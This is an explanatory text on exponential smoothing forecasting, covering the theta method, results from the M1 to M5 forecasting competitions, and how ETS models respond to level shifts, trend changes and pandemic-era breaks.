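SES with a drift of $b$ per period forecasts $\ell_n + b\,[h + (1-\alpha)/\alpha]$ for $h$ periods ahead, where $\ell_n$ is the ordinary SES level. The term $b(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ corrects for that level's lag behind the drift. The forecast is identical to the theta method's when $b = B/2$, where $B$ is the regression slope. For example, if the regression slope is 2, alpha is 0.5 and the SES level is 100, both methods forecast 102 for the next period and 113 for 12 periods ahead. *Models for optimising the theta method and their relationship to state space models* (Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2016) gives the starting level that makes the two forecasts exactly equal for short histories too.

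They also estimate from the data how much to exaggerate the deviations. If the second series multiplies them by $\theta$ instead of 2, and the weights in the average change to match, the drift becomes $(1 - 1/\theta)B$. With $\theta$ at 1 there is no drift and the method is plain SES. The original value of 2 keeps half of the regression slope, and very large values keep nearly all of it. Theta therefore discounts a trend, as damping does, but in a different way. At a damping factor of 0.9, the damped trend uses 90% of its estimated trend one period ahead, 54% over 12 periods and 35% over 24. The original Theta method uses half at every horizon, so its forecasts never level off.

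Gardner wrote in 2005 that nobody knew why half the slope should be better than any other fraction, or when a fixed drift is preferable to a trend that the method keeps updating. Estimation error may partly explain why half works. If the true trends in a collection of series average zero, and vary as much as the errors in estimating them, the best forecast on average uses half of each estimated trend. The first condition doesn't hold in collections where most series grow. Long, steady series have much smaller estimation errors, so the best fraction for them could be well above half.

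## How exponential smoothing did in the forecasting competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organised the M competitions, including M3, which made the Theta method well known. In each competition, participants forecast the hidden last part of many series. Exponential smoothing did well from the start, which is a major reason it became a default method.

### M1 (1982)

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 series from firms, industries and national statistics. An expert ran each method, whereas in an earlier study one person had run every method. Forecasts reached 6 years ahead for the 181 yearly series, 8 quarters for the 203 quarterly series and 18 months for the 617 monthly series. The Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst inspects each series and chooses an ARIMA model for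 it, took more than an hour per series. The experts for Box-Jenkins and two other methods forecast only 111 of the series, taking every ninth one from a random starting point.

Seasonally adjusted SES, Holt's method and Holt-Winters all did well one and two periods ahead. From three to six periods ahead, the smoothing methods with a trend stayed near the top, but SES did not. Lewandowski's FORSYS, which damps every trend, was the best method beyond six periods. SES was weakest on yearly data, where trends are strong, but did relatively better than Holt-Winters and Box-Jenkins on monthly data.

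Averaged over all the data, these differences were small. Makridakis and colleagues ranked the methods on each series, and none of the leading methods had an average rank significantly different from that of seasonally adjusted SES, on either the full collection or the subsample. The comparison with Box-Jenkins used only 111 series, however, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The methods differed clearly on particular types of data. Emanuel Parzen's method, a relative of ARIMA, had an average percentage error of 11.2% on macroeconomic series and 18.4% on series from firms, while FORSYS had 18.2% and 13.7%. Each of these figures is based on about 35 series. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods lose their advantage when a series is very random, as the monthly and company data were.

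The M1 competition also included the average of the forecasts from six methods, five of which were forms of exponential smoothing. This plain average was more accurate than any of the six. A weighted average, with weights based on how well each method had fitted the past data, did well, but not as well as the plain one. M1 is therefore good evidence for exponential smoothing as a family and weaker evidence for relying on any one smoothing model.

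The parameters that give the best one-step forecasts may be poor for distant horizons, a problem Tiao and Xu later analysed. The competition also tested a remedy. Makridakis and colleagues refitted Holt's method separately for each of the 18 horizons and found no significant gain. Refitting apparently helped less on real series than in the AR(1) example in the previous section.

### Ninety-nine rules against one damped trend

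M1's organisers advised forecasters to choose their method according to the type of data. In 1992 Fred Collopy and Scott Armstrong built a system that did so. They studied how five experts made forecasts and derived 99 rules, which weighted the forecasts of four simple methods according to 18 features of the series. On M1's yearly data, the system was more accurate than an equally weighted combination, but a person had to identify many of the features. In 1996 Vokurka and colleagues published an expert system that identified them automatically. In another version of their system, the user looked at the series and picked the method.

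Gardner (1999), in *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, fitted a damped trend to all 126 yearly series that Vokurka and colleagues used. The table gives median absolute percentage errors.

| Method | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | All six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped trend | 2.6 | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Expert system, user picks the method | 3.6 | 15.1 | 8.4 |
| Expert system, automatic | 3.4 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
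| Equally weighted combination | 6.9 | 21.8 | 12.4 |
| Random walk | 5.6 | 26.2 | 15.7 |

Some of the damped trend's lead came from how Gardner fitted it. He minimised absolute errors, which the comparison was based on, while the expert system minimised squared errors. He also corrected outliers and cut irrelevant early data from 16 series after looking at their graphs. With squared errors and unadjusted data, the damped trend's median error over all six years was 8.4%, the same as the user-guided system's and still well below the automatic system's.

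Collopy and Armstrong's rule-based system was a stronger competitor. On the 90 series for which they had published results, the damped trend had a slightly lower error one year ahead (2.8% against 3.0%), but the rules had a lower error six years ahead (11.9% against 14.8%). Gardner could not test whether these differences were statistically significant because he did not have the other systems' errors for each series. A few series strongly influenced the differences. One had declined by 10% over the last six years of its history and then grew by 250% over the next six, while the damped trend forecast a further decline.

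Gardner concluded that neither system was consistently more accurate than the damped trend, which is far easier to run and understand. His test covers only short yearly series, so it does not show whether rules would help with seasonal data. The equally weighted combination did much worse than the damped trend here, so averaging does not guarantee accuracy, and the result depends on which methods are averaged.

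### M3 (2000)

After a small second competition, Makridakis and Michèle Hibon organised M3, which tested 24 methods on 3,003 series. The International Institute of Forecasters lists 645 yearly, 756 quarterly and 1,428 monthly series, and 174 at other intervals. More than half of the series came from firms or national economies. The main accuracy measure was sMAPE. According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition*, the organisers deliberately included researchers who worked on neural networks, but reached conclusions similar to those of the earlier competitions.

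Theta had the lowest sMAPE, 13.01%, ahead of the commercial packages ForecastPro (13.19%) and ForecastX (13.49%). Theta is SES with a fixed drift, which makes it a close relative of the ETS models.

The automatic ETS procedure did not yet exist in 2000. The developers of the R package forecast later ran ets() and their automatic ARIMA function on the same series and recalculated the scores of the original entries. The recalculated sMAPE values are slightly lower than the published ones.

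| Method | sMAPE | Percentage error | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 12.76 | 17.42 | 1.39 |
| Average of ETS and ARIMA | 12.77 | 17.68 | 1.40 |
| ForecastPro | 13.06 | 18.00 | 1.47 |
| ETS | 13.07 | 17.69 | 1.43 |
| ForecastX | 13.09 | 17.35 | 1.42 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 13.57 | 18.72 | 1.45 |

ETS was about as accurate as the best commercial software of the time. Hyndman and Khandakar reported that it was especially accurate on seasonal series and up to about six periods ahead, which its average over all horizons does not show. ARIMA alone was less accurate than ETS on all three measures, but averaging the two methods' forecasts was almost as accurate as Theta. Averaging helps because the two methods often err in opposite directions, so part of their errors cancels.

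The held-out values had been public for years, and the developers had tried earlier versions of the procedure on the same data, so this was not a blind test. In *The M4 competition*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) acknowledge that researchers had used the M3 series so often that new methods tended to overfit them, and that some had chosen settings to achieve a desired accuracy on the known outcomes.

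### M4 (2018)

M4 used 100,000 new series and added weekly, daily and hourly data. It ran from January to May 2018, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*, and scored methods by OWA. The organisers also scored 95% prediction intervals for the first time and published the code of most entries.

The organizers entered their own benchmarks, including ETS and automatic ARIMA from the forecast package. Another was Comb, the simple average of SES, Holt's method and the damped trend, all fitted to seasonally adjusted data. The scores below come from the full results that Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos published in 2020.

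| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (1st place) | 11.4 | 1.54 | 0.821 |
| Combination weighted by series features (2nd place) | 11.7 | 1.55 | 0.838 |
| Theta | 12.3 | 1.70 | 0.897 |
| Comb | 12.6 | 1.66 | 0.898 |
| ARIMA | 12.7 | 1.67 | 0.903 |
| Damped trend | 12.7 | 1.68 | 0.907 |
| ETS | 12.7 | 1.68 | 0.908 |
| Holt | 13.8 | 1.77 | 0.971 |
| SES | 13.1 | 1.89 | 0.975 |
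| Naive2 | 13.6 | 1.91 | 1.000 |

On the 100,000 series of the M4 competition, ETS was 9% more accurate than Naive2 and scored almost the same as a damped trend fitted to every series. Gardner had found in 2005 that selecting models by AIC was also about as accurate as always using a damped trend, so automatic selection still had no clear advantage after the switch to AICc.

Comb did slightly better than ETS, although two of the three methods it averages did much worse. Because SES forecasts no growth, averaging it with the other two reduces the forecast trend, as damping does. The average also does not depend on choosing the right model for each series.

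More elaborate combinations improved accuracy more. *The M4 Competition*, the organisers' first report, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. Several included ETS. Fiorucci and Louzada weighted Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA by their accuracy on earlier parts of each series, and their OWA was 0.843. Petropoulos and Svetunkov took the median forecast of four models, including ETS and ARIMA, and reached 0.848 without estimating any weights. ETS alone was about 7% less accurate than either. Petropoulos and Makridakis report that the median of the six best entries had a significantly better average rank than any single entry.

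### The machine-learning entries and the hybrid

While M4 was still running, its organisers published a comparison of ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones. The machine-learning methods were less accurate at every horizon. Of the six pure machine-learning entries in M4, none beat Comb and only one beat Naive2, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*. That entry had an OWA of 0.915, slightly worse than ETS.

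The winner was a mixture of the two approaches by Slawek Smyl, then at Uber. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes a system in which exponential smoothing tracks the level and season of each series while a neural network forecasts the rest. For monthly and quarterly data, the equations are

$$\ell_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+m} = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_t, \qquad \hat{y}_{t+h} = \ell_t\,s_{t+h}\,e^{z_h}$$

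The first two equations are the Holt-Winters method without its trend, and $s_t$ is the seasonal factor for period $t$. The system divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, then passes them to the network, which returns one number $z_h$ for each period ahead. If the level is 200, the seasonal factor is 1.3 and the network returns 0.05, the forecast is 200 × 1.3 × 1.051 ≈ 273.

In the hybrid, each series has its own alpha, gamma and starting seasonal factors, and training adjusts these together with a network that many series share. The network replaces the trend state, which a standard ETS model estimates from one series. Because it is shared, the network can learn from thousands of other series how growth usually continues or fades. The hybrid is also a combination, since its final forecasts are averages over several trained networks. The competition results do not show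 how much each of these features contributed to its lead.

The hybrid's sMAPE was 9.4% lower than Comb's, but the hybrid took far more computing. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) gives computing times of 6 days for the hybrid, 32 days for the runner-up and 12 seconds for the naive forecast. One reason is that each series has its own parameters. With two smoothing parameters and twelve seasonal factors each, 48,000 monthly series have 672,000 parameters. Redd, Khin and Marini (2019) rewrote the program to process many series at once on a graphics processor, which made training up to 322 times as fast with similar accuracy.

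The size of the lead also depends on the type of data, as the sMAPE for each frequency shows.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Daily | Hourly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 16.3 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 3.05 | 18.4 |
| Damped trend | 15.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.06 | 19.3 |
| ETS | 15.4 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 3.05 | 17.3 |
| ARIMA | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 3.19 | 14.0 |
| Theta | 14.6 | 10.3 | 13.0 | 3.05 | 18.1 |
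| Comb | 14.8 | 10.2 | 13.4 | 2.98 | 22.1 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 13.2 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 3.17 | 9.3 |

On daily data, ETS was no better than Naive2, and the hybrid was worse than both. Many of the daily series were financial, and those are close to random walks. On hourly data, the hybrid's error was little more than half that of ETS. The software set the ETS seasonal cycle to 24 hours, so ETS could not model differences between days of the week, while the hybrid modelled the daily and weekly cycles together. For hourly data, this column is more informative than the OWA, which hardly reflects the hourly series.

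The two most accurate methods also had prediction intervals that contained close to 95% of the outcomes. According to the University of Nicosia, the organisers knew of no earlier method that had done this.

### Objections to the competitions

Critics have long said that the series in these competitions do not represent the series people need to forecast. M1's organisers said themselves that theirs were not a random sample. M4 is mostly yearly, quarterly and monthly business and economic data, without zeros or outside information such as prices or promotions. These conditions favour ETS. A neural network trained on a single yearly series has only a few dozen observations to learn from, so the poor results of the pure machine-learning entries are weak evidence about longer series or networks trained on many series together.

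Brundage (2019), in *The M4 Forecasting Competition*, praised the contest but thought it differed from the forecasting problems he had worked on at Google. He and his colleague Fry proposed five real problems for future competitions. Petropoulos and Makridakis accepted that M4 was not fully representative, but replied that a perfect competition would need all the data that people forecast, with forecasts made in real time. They added that competitions are useful in the same way as laboratory experiments.

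sMAPE drew objections too. On growing series it counts against methods that damp the trend, because it favours high forecasts. The choice of measure did change the order of the leading methods in M3, where ForecastX had a lower plain percentage error than Theta. In M4 the organisers answered this objection by giving MASE half the weight. Theta had a lower sMAPE than Comb and a higher MASE, and the two ended up 0.001 apart, so the competition gives no reason to prefer one of them to the other.

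A single average also makes the ranking sensitive to failures on a small part of the data. Five versions of Ata, a method related to exponential smoothing, ranked 51st to 55th overall but did better when their developers left out the daily series, about 4% of the total.

M4 is now subject to the same overfitting as M3. Its held-out values have been public since 2018, and developers still evaluate new methods, including pretrained models, on them.

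### M5 (2020)

M5 addressed several of the objections to M4. Its data were more than five years of daily sales for 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in the United States, along with prices, promotions and a calendar of events. Many products sold nothing on most days. Participants forecast the next 28 days of sales for all 30,490 combinations of product and store, and total sales at 11 higher levels, such as departments, stores, states and all products in all stores.

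The score was a relative of MASE that uses squared errors:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{mean squared forecast error over the 28 days}}{\text{mean squared one-day error of the naive forecast within the history}}}$$

Scoring by absolute error would have favoured useless forecasts, because if a product sells on fewer than half of all days, forecasting zero every day gives the lowest average absolute error. The organisers weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars and gave the 12 levels equal weight.

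The best benchmark was bottom-up exponential smoothing. For each product in each store, the software chose an ETS model using an information criterion. It then added up the product forecasts to get the totals, including those for each store. The benchmark ignored prices, promotions and events.

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2022) counted 5,507 teams in M5. About 48% of them beat the naive forecast, 36% beat the seasonal naive forecast, and only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat exponential smoothing. Anyone could enter the contest on Kaggle, and many teams probably put in little effort. The result therefore shows that it is easy to do worse than ETS with a more complicated method, but it is weaker evidence of what a skilled team can achieve.

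In M5, the winning team's error was about 22% lower than exponential smoothing's, though the margin varied widely across aggregation levels. The team used LightGBM, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees. It trained the models on many products together, with prices and calendar events among the inputs, and averaged six models for each series. Pure machine learning clearly won M5, which it had not done in M4.

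| Level | Bottom-up exponential smoothing | Winner | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales, one series | 0.426 | 0.199 | 53% |
| Product in a store, 30,490 series | 0.915 | 0.884 | 3% |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.671 | 0.520 | 22% |

For a single product in a single store, most day-to-day variation is random, and even the best team could predict little more of it than ETS did. These random errors largely cancel in the totals, leaving the errors that thousands of products share. For example, when a holiday raises sales throughout a store, a separate ETS model for each product has no information about the holiday, so the errors add up.

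The ETS benchmark in M5 did not use prices or events, so the results don't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the extra information. M5 also covered only one retailer over a single 28-day period. In this test, how much accuracy a retailer would lose by using ETS depended on the decision. Its error was more than twice the winner's for the whole chain's 28-day sales, but about 3% higher for restocking one product in one store.

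## What ETS does when the series changes its behaviour

The competition scores are averages over many series, so they are of little use for judging how well exponential smoothing forecasts an individual series when its behaviour changes. A shop's sales can jump because a rival closes, or a product's sales can stop growing because everyone who wants one has one. Researchers call such changes distribution shifts, and economists call the abrupt ones structural breaks.

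A method that uses only the past values of a series cannot anticipate a change after the forecast origin. If sales then jump by 10 units, the forecast will be 10 units too low. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore placed the break in their simulated series before the forecast origin, where a method can respond well by forecasting from the new level or badly by returning to the old one.

Updating forecasts frequently reduces the total error after a level shift. Suppose a firm forecasts a whole year in December, and the level jumps by 10 units in March. The forecasts for March to December are each 10 units too low, a total of 100. If the firm forecasts one month ahead every month, using simple exponential smoothing with an alpha of 0.5, its errors are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, a total of about 20.

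### A jump in the level

The error after a jump follows directly from the error-correction form. Suppose a series without noise stands at 100, the smoothed level is also 100, and the series jumps to 110 and stays there. The first error is 10. The level rises by $\alpha \times 10$, which leaves an error of $(1-\alpha) \times 10$, and every further observation multiplies what remains by $1-\alpha$ again. If the jump has size $J$, the error remaining after $k$ observations at the new level is

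$$J\,(1-\alpha)^k$$

| Observations since a jump of 10 | Alpha 0.1 | Alpha 0.2 | Alpha 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

A high alpha has a price when nothing changes. Take a series with a constant mean and independent noise of variance $\omega^2$. The best forecast is the mean, but the smoothed level moves with the noise. It is a weighted sum of past observations with weights $\alpha$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, $\alpha(1-\alpha)^2$ and so on, and the squares of these weights add up to $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. The next observation brings its own noise, so the one-step squared error is

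$$\omega^2\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\right) = \frac{2}{2-\alpha}\,\omega^2$$

This is 1.11 times the noise variance with an alpha of 0.2 and 1.33 times with an alpha of 0.5.

The two formulas together show how often jumps must occur for an alpha of 0.5 to be more accurate than 0.2. After a jump, the squared errors with 0.5 add up to $1.44J^2$ less than with 0.2, but the higher alpha adds $0.22\,\omega^2$ to the expected squared error in every period. It is therefore more accurate on average only if jumps come more often than about once in $6.5\,(J/\omega)^2$ periods. For jumps of 10 units and noise with a standard deviation of 5, that is once in 26 periods. If jumps are rarer, a fixed alpha of 0.2 is better on average, even though it adapts slowly after each one.

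A jump in level is harder to absorb when the model includes a trend. Holt's method adds a share of every error to the trend as well as the level, so it treats part of the jump as growth. The next table gives the error of a forecast 12 periods ahead, made five observations after a jump of 10 units, with alpha = 0.3 and beta = 0.05.

| Model | Error 12 periods ahead |
|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing | 1.7 too low |
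| Damped trend, factor 0.9 | 5.0 too high |
| Undamped trend | 13.1 too high |

By the fifth observation, the undamped model's level is almost exactly right, but its trend is 1.1 units per period too steep. Its forecast a year ahead is further off than if the model had not adjusted to the jump.

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested how forecasting methods respond to a level shift in simulated monthly data. They generated panels of 300 seasonal series with 144 observations each, then added one shift of three times the typical series' standard deviation to a copy of each series. Each method forecast the last 18 months of both versions, so the difference in MASE measures the effect of the shift alone. They repeated this five times for each position of the shift.

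Any shift six or more months before the origin, however old, slightly reduced AutoETS's accuracy. With an alpha of 0.2, the level estimate would still be missing about a quarter of a jump after six observations, so the small loss suggests that the fitted alphas were higher. The seasonal naive forecast lost accuracy only from shifts within the last year, since it uses no older data. NHITS, a neural network that received only the last 18 observations, was almost unaffected by shifts before that window but did badly when one fell inside it. For a shift six months back, AutoETS did far better than either. The series came from one kind of process, and every shift was an abrupt and permanent change of level, the kind that the level equation handles best.

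### Why models with a fixed mean do worse

Economists have studied the same problem in larger models. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that a wrong model alone seldom causes forecasts to fail. If the process stays the same, a model that leaves out relevant variables forecasts about as well as it fitted the past. Forecasts fail when the long-run mean of the series moves, a change they call a location shift. If the other parameters change and the mean does not, the errors become larger but still average zero.

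A stationary autoregression forecasts a return to a fixed mean, so its forecasts stay biased after the level of the series shifts. Suppose a forecaster fitted the model $y_t = 100 + 0.5\,(y_{t-1} - 100) + u_t$, and the series now fluctuates around 110. The one-step forecasts average 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 105, which is 5 too low, until the forecaster re-estimates the mean. At longer horizons the forecasts return to 100, and the error approaches 10. Simple exponential smoothing has no fixed mean, so its forecasts move towards the new level. With an alpha of 0.2 and a starting level of 100, its average error falls below 5 after four observations at the new level and keeps shrinking.

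Castle and colleagues show that this weakness belongs to a whole class of models, including ordinary regressions and the systems of equations that economists use to forecast national economies. These models always correct towards the old equilibrium, even if they described the economy perfectly before the break. Castle and colleagues class the exponentially weighted average as relatively robust to location shifts.

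They also describe ways to give other models the same property. Intercept correction adds the model's recent error to its next forecast. In the example above, adding the last error removes the bias of 5 after a single observation. But that error also contains one period's noise, so the squared error of the corrected forecast is twice the noise variance. Another method differences the estimated model and forecasts from the result, which in effect replaces the old means with the latest observations. Castle and colleagues compare such corrections to insurance, because the forecaster accepts a higher error variance in quiet times to avoid long runs of errors in the same direction after a break. They add that the corrections do not always work.

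### Changes in trend and season

Beta controls how ETS responds when a trend reverses. Suppose Holt's undamped method, with an alpha of 0.3 and a beta of 0.05, forecasts a series that has been growing by 2 units per period and starts falling by 2. The first forecast after the reversal is 4 too high. The error then grows because the estimated trend is still positive, and it peaks at 8.7 in the fifth period. The estimated trend turns negative only after the sixth observation. After the fifth observation, the forecast for 12 periods ahead is 32 too high.

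Doubling beta to 0.1 turns the trend negative after four observations, but it also makes long-horizon forecasts more sensitive to noise. If the one-step errors have a standard deviation of 5, the model's standard deviation 24 periods ahead rises from 23.5 to 39.6. Damping protects against a change in trend with less added variability, because it discounts the estimated trend more heavily at long horizons.

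The damping factor also controls the forecast when a trend levels off. Suppose sales are at 100, they grew by 2 units in the last period, and the gap to a ceiling of 118 shrinks by 10% per period. A damped trend with a factor of 0.9 reproduces this curve exactly. On monthly data, an undamped trend forecasts 148 two years ahead, when the true value is 116.6. But the factor is estimated from the data, and growth is still speeding up in the early part of an S-shaped curve. The data then contain no evidence for strong damping, and the forecast can climb far past the ceiling.

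ETS adapts slowly to a change in the seasonal pattern because it updates each season's effect only once per cycle. Suppose the December effect of a monthly series falls from 30 to 10, gamma is 0.1 and alpha is 0.3. The first December forecast is 20 too high. ETS then lowers its estimate of the December effect by only 2 and the level by 6, so the January forecast is 6 too low although nothing about January has changed. The level recovers within a few months, but the December forecast is still about 12 too high after five years. With a gamma of 0.5 it would be less than 1 too high, but half of the noise in any one December would carry over into the next December's forecast.

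A poor estimate of gamma, the seasonal smoothing parameter, can make the forecast unusable. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated monthly series whose seasonal pattern drifts from year to year. With 96 months of history, AutoETS in StatsForecast had an average MASE of 2.41, compared with 1.04 for R's ets() on the same process. StatsForecast's optimiser set gamma close to zero, while R's set it high.

### How an old break distorts the fit

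A break affects the forecasts long after the level has adapted to it, because the software estimates alpha and the error variance from the whole history. Take a series of $n$ observations with constant mean and noise variance $\omega^2$, apart from one jump of size $J$ well before the end. Without the jump the best alpha is close to 0. With it, the expected sum of squared errors is

$$\frac{2n\omega^2}{2-\alpha} + \frac{J^2}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

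The first term is the noise cost over all periods, and the second is the sum of the squared errors that the jump causes. The alpha that minimises the total satisfies

$$\alpha^2 = c\,(1-\alpha), \qquad c = \frac{J^2}{n\,\omega^2}$$

This is the formula for the best alpha in Muth's two-error model, with $c$ in place of the signal-to-noise ratio. Fitting a single alpha to the whole history therefore treats one large jump like many small level changes spread evenly over that period. At this alpha, the estimated variance of the one-step errors is $\omega^2/(1-\alpha)$.

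The table shows the effect for 100 observations, giving the standard deviation of the forecast error 12 periods ahead as a multiple of the noise standard deviation. The last column gives the actual standard deviation of the error if no further break occurs.

| Size of the jump, in noise standard deviations | Fitted alpha | Model's standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
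| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.5 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2.1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 3.7 | 1.20 |

After a jump of 5 noise standard deviations, the intervals a year ahead are almost twice as wide as they need to be for a year without a jump. But the 95% interval extends only 4.1 noise standard deviations either side of the forecast, so a second such jump would still fall outside it. Because the model assumes normal errors, it accounts for a rare large break by widening the intervals for every year. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, the 80% intervals of every classical method contained at least 96% of outcomes on series with one large break.

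The fitted alpha also rises too late. The error on the first observation after a jump is unavoidable whatever alpha is, so it has no effect on the fit. With a jump of 5 noise standard deviations in 100 observations, the fitted alpha is still close to 0 after two observations at the new level, reaches 0.30 after three, and later approaches 0.39. It is therefore low in the first two periods, when a high value would help most, and stays high for years after the series is stable again.

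### Letting alpha vary

Adaptive smoothing raises alpha after large errors and lowers it again when the series settles. Trigg and Leach proposed the best-known version in 1967. It keeps two smoothed averages, one of the forecast errors and one of their absolute sizes, and uses their ratio as alpha:

$$E_t = \delta\,\varepsilon_t + (1-\delta)E_{t-1}, \qquad M_t = \delta\,|\varepsilon_t| + (1-\delta)M_{t-1}, \qquad \alpha_t = \left|\frac{E_t}{M_t}\right|$$

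Alpha can adapt to a change in level if it is set at each step to $|E_t|/M_t$, where $E_t$ is the smoothed forecast error and $M_t$ is the smoothed absolute error, both updated with weight $\delta$. Errors that alternate in sign cancel in $E_t$, so alpha stays small, while a run of errors in one direction brings it close to 1. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.2, past errors have averaged zero with a typical size of 4, and the level jumps by 20. Then $E_t$ is 4, $M_t$ is 7.2 and alpha rises to 0.56. If the series stays at the new level, alpha is 0.66 after the next observation and the remaining error is 3.0, compared with 12.8 for a fixed alpha of 0.2.

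The ratio also responds to chance. On errors with no pattern, it averages about a third when $\delta$ is 0.2, so the method's quick response makes it react to noise even in quiet periods. It responds to a single spike as it does to a jump. Forecasters had used such ratios as tracking signals, to warn that a forecast had gone off course, but according to Gardner the subject had disappeared from the research literature by 2005.

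Taylor's smooth transition method, from 2004, estimates from the data how strongly alpha should respond:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,a + bV_t}}$$

$V_t$ is a variable that the user chooses, such as the absolute size of the latest error, and the software fits $a$ and $b$ to the history. With $a$ at 1.4 and $b$ at −0.1, alpha is 0.20 after a perfect forecast and 0.65 after an error of 20. If $b$ is zero, the method is ordinary simple exponential smoothing. If $b$ is positive, alpha falls after a large error, which suits a series whose large errors are mostly passing disturbances. The fitted $b$ can therefore reflect whether past large errors were mostly lasting changes or passing disturbances, but the history must contain several of them. Gardner called this the first adaptive method with credible evidence of better accuracy than a fixed alpha, though his assessment covers only smoothing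 without a trend or season. The standard ETS functions keep their parameters fixed.

### Shorter histories and known breaks

Another remedy is to refit the model using only the data since the break. The break then no longer distorts alpha or the error variance, but refitting requires a date for the break and enough data after it. In a monthly series, a break two years ago leaves only 24 observations, and AICc will select a non-seasonal model unless the forecaster allows only seasonal ones.

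*Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2023) cites a 2007 finding by Pesaran and Timmermann that combining two forecasts from the same model, one fitted to the full history and one to the data since a break, can improve accuracy. The full history makes the parameter estimates more stable, and the recent data keep the forecast close to the new conditions. In studies of macroeconomic data, relying on the estimated break alone did not always improve forecasts, because the break's date and size are uncertain.

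A forecaster who knows when the level moved can add an external variable to the model that is 0 before the break and 1 from then on. Its coefficient estimates the jump. Suppose a stable series jumps by 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and three observations have arrived since. The average of those three observations estimates the new level with a standard error of about 1.2, while smoothing with an alpha of 0.2 is still 5.1 too low. Including the variable also keeps the jump from inflating alpha or the intervals. If the change is temporary, the forecaster has to know when to set the variable back to 0.

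The expected effect of a planned change belongs inside the forecast equation, as Williams and Miller recommend. Suppose the level is 100, alpha is 0.3, and the firm expects a price rise to cut sales by 15 units. Actual sales are 82. With the adjustment inside the model, the forecast is 85, the error is −3 and the next forecast is 84.1. If a manager instead subtracts 15 from the finished forecast each month, the model's own forecast is 100, so its error is −18 and the level falls to 94.6. The manager then subtracts 15 again and publishes 79.6. If sales stay at 82 and the manager keeps subtracting 15, the level approaches 82 and the published forecast approaches 67, because the price rise is counted twice.

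### Forecasts through the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic was a test of these remedies on many series at once. Hu and colleagues used data on hourly parcel deliveries by Stuart, a delivery platform, in 294 areas of the United Kingdom from January 2019 to March 2021. Demand collapsed for several weeks in the first lockdown and then grew to several times its earlier level in most areas. A statistical test found about eleven breaks per area on average, including 181 across all areas on 22 and 23 March 2020.

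Every night, each method forecast the next seven days. Hu and colleagues tested the daily forecast errors for changes in mean or variance. When they found a change, they took the simple average of two forecasts, one from the full history and one from the data since the change. They did this for their own regression model, ETS, seasonal ARIMA and an LSTM, a neural network that processes a series step by step. Prophet, Facebook's forecasting package, detects changes in trend itself. The table shows symmetric percentage errors one day ahead, scaled so that their regression model's error is 100.

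| Method | To March 2020 | With break detection | From April 2020 | With break detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETS | 106.8 | 104.8 | 101.6 | 99.0 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 115.0 | 110.9 | 104.9 | 101.5 |
| LSTM | 111.4 | 106.7 | 121.1 | 106.2 |
| Prophet | – | 103.7 | – | 115.5 |
| Same hour last week | 125.2 | – | 120.3 | – |

ETS was the best of the standard methods in the year after the first lockdown, although ets() cannot model the weekly cycle of 105 business hours. Break detection lowered its error by 2.5% in that period, compared with 12% for the LSTM. ETS would be expected to gain less because its level equation already discounts old data, as break detection does. A more elaborate version of the regression model, with automatic predictor selection, scored 94.2 and beat ETS with break detection by about 5%.

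The March 2020 breaks fall at the end of the earlier period in this table, so the later period tests forecasting in an unstable year, not the response to the first shock. The results fit the trade-off between adapting quickly and avoiding noise. More weight on the full history worked better before the pandemic, and more weight on recent data worked better after it. Nobody could have known the best weights in advance, and only equal weights did well in both periods.

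Temporary shifts are harder for ETS than permanent ones. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) used an ETS model for the slowly changing level of electricity demand in France and Germany. When lockdowns cut demand in spring 2020, a flat forecast carried the low level forward, but demand stayed low only for a while. The study then added a variable for the lockdown dates, which would not have been known when the forecasts were made. The estimated lockdown effect was 5.6 gigawatts in France and 3.3 in Germany. Adding the variable reduced the average errors in France, but another model still had the lowest errors, and the study concluded that such breaks remain hard to capture in ETS even when the dates are known.

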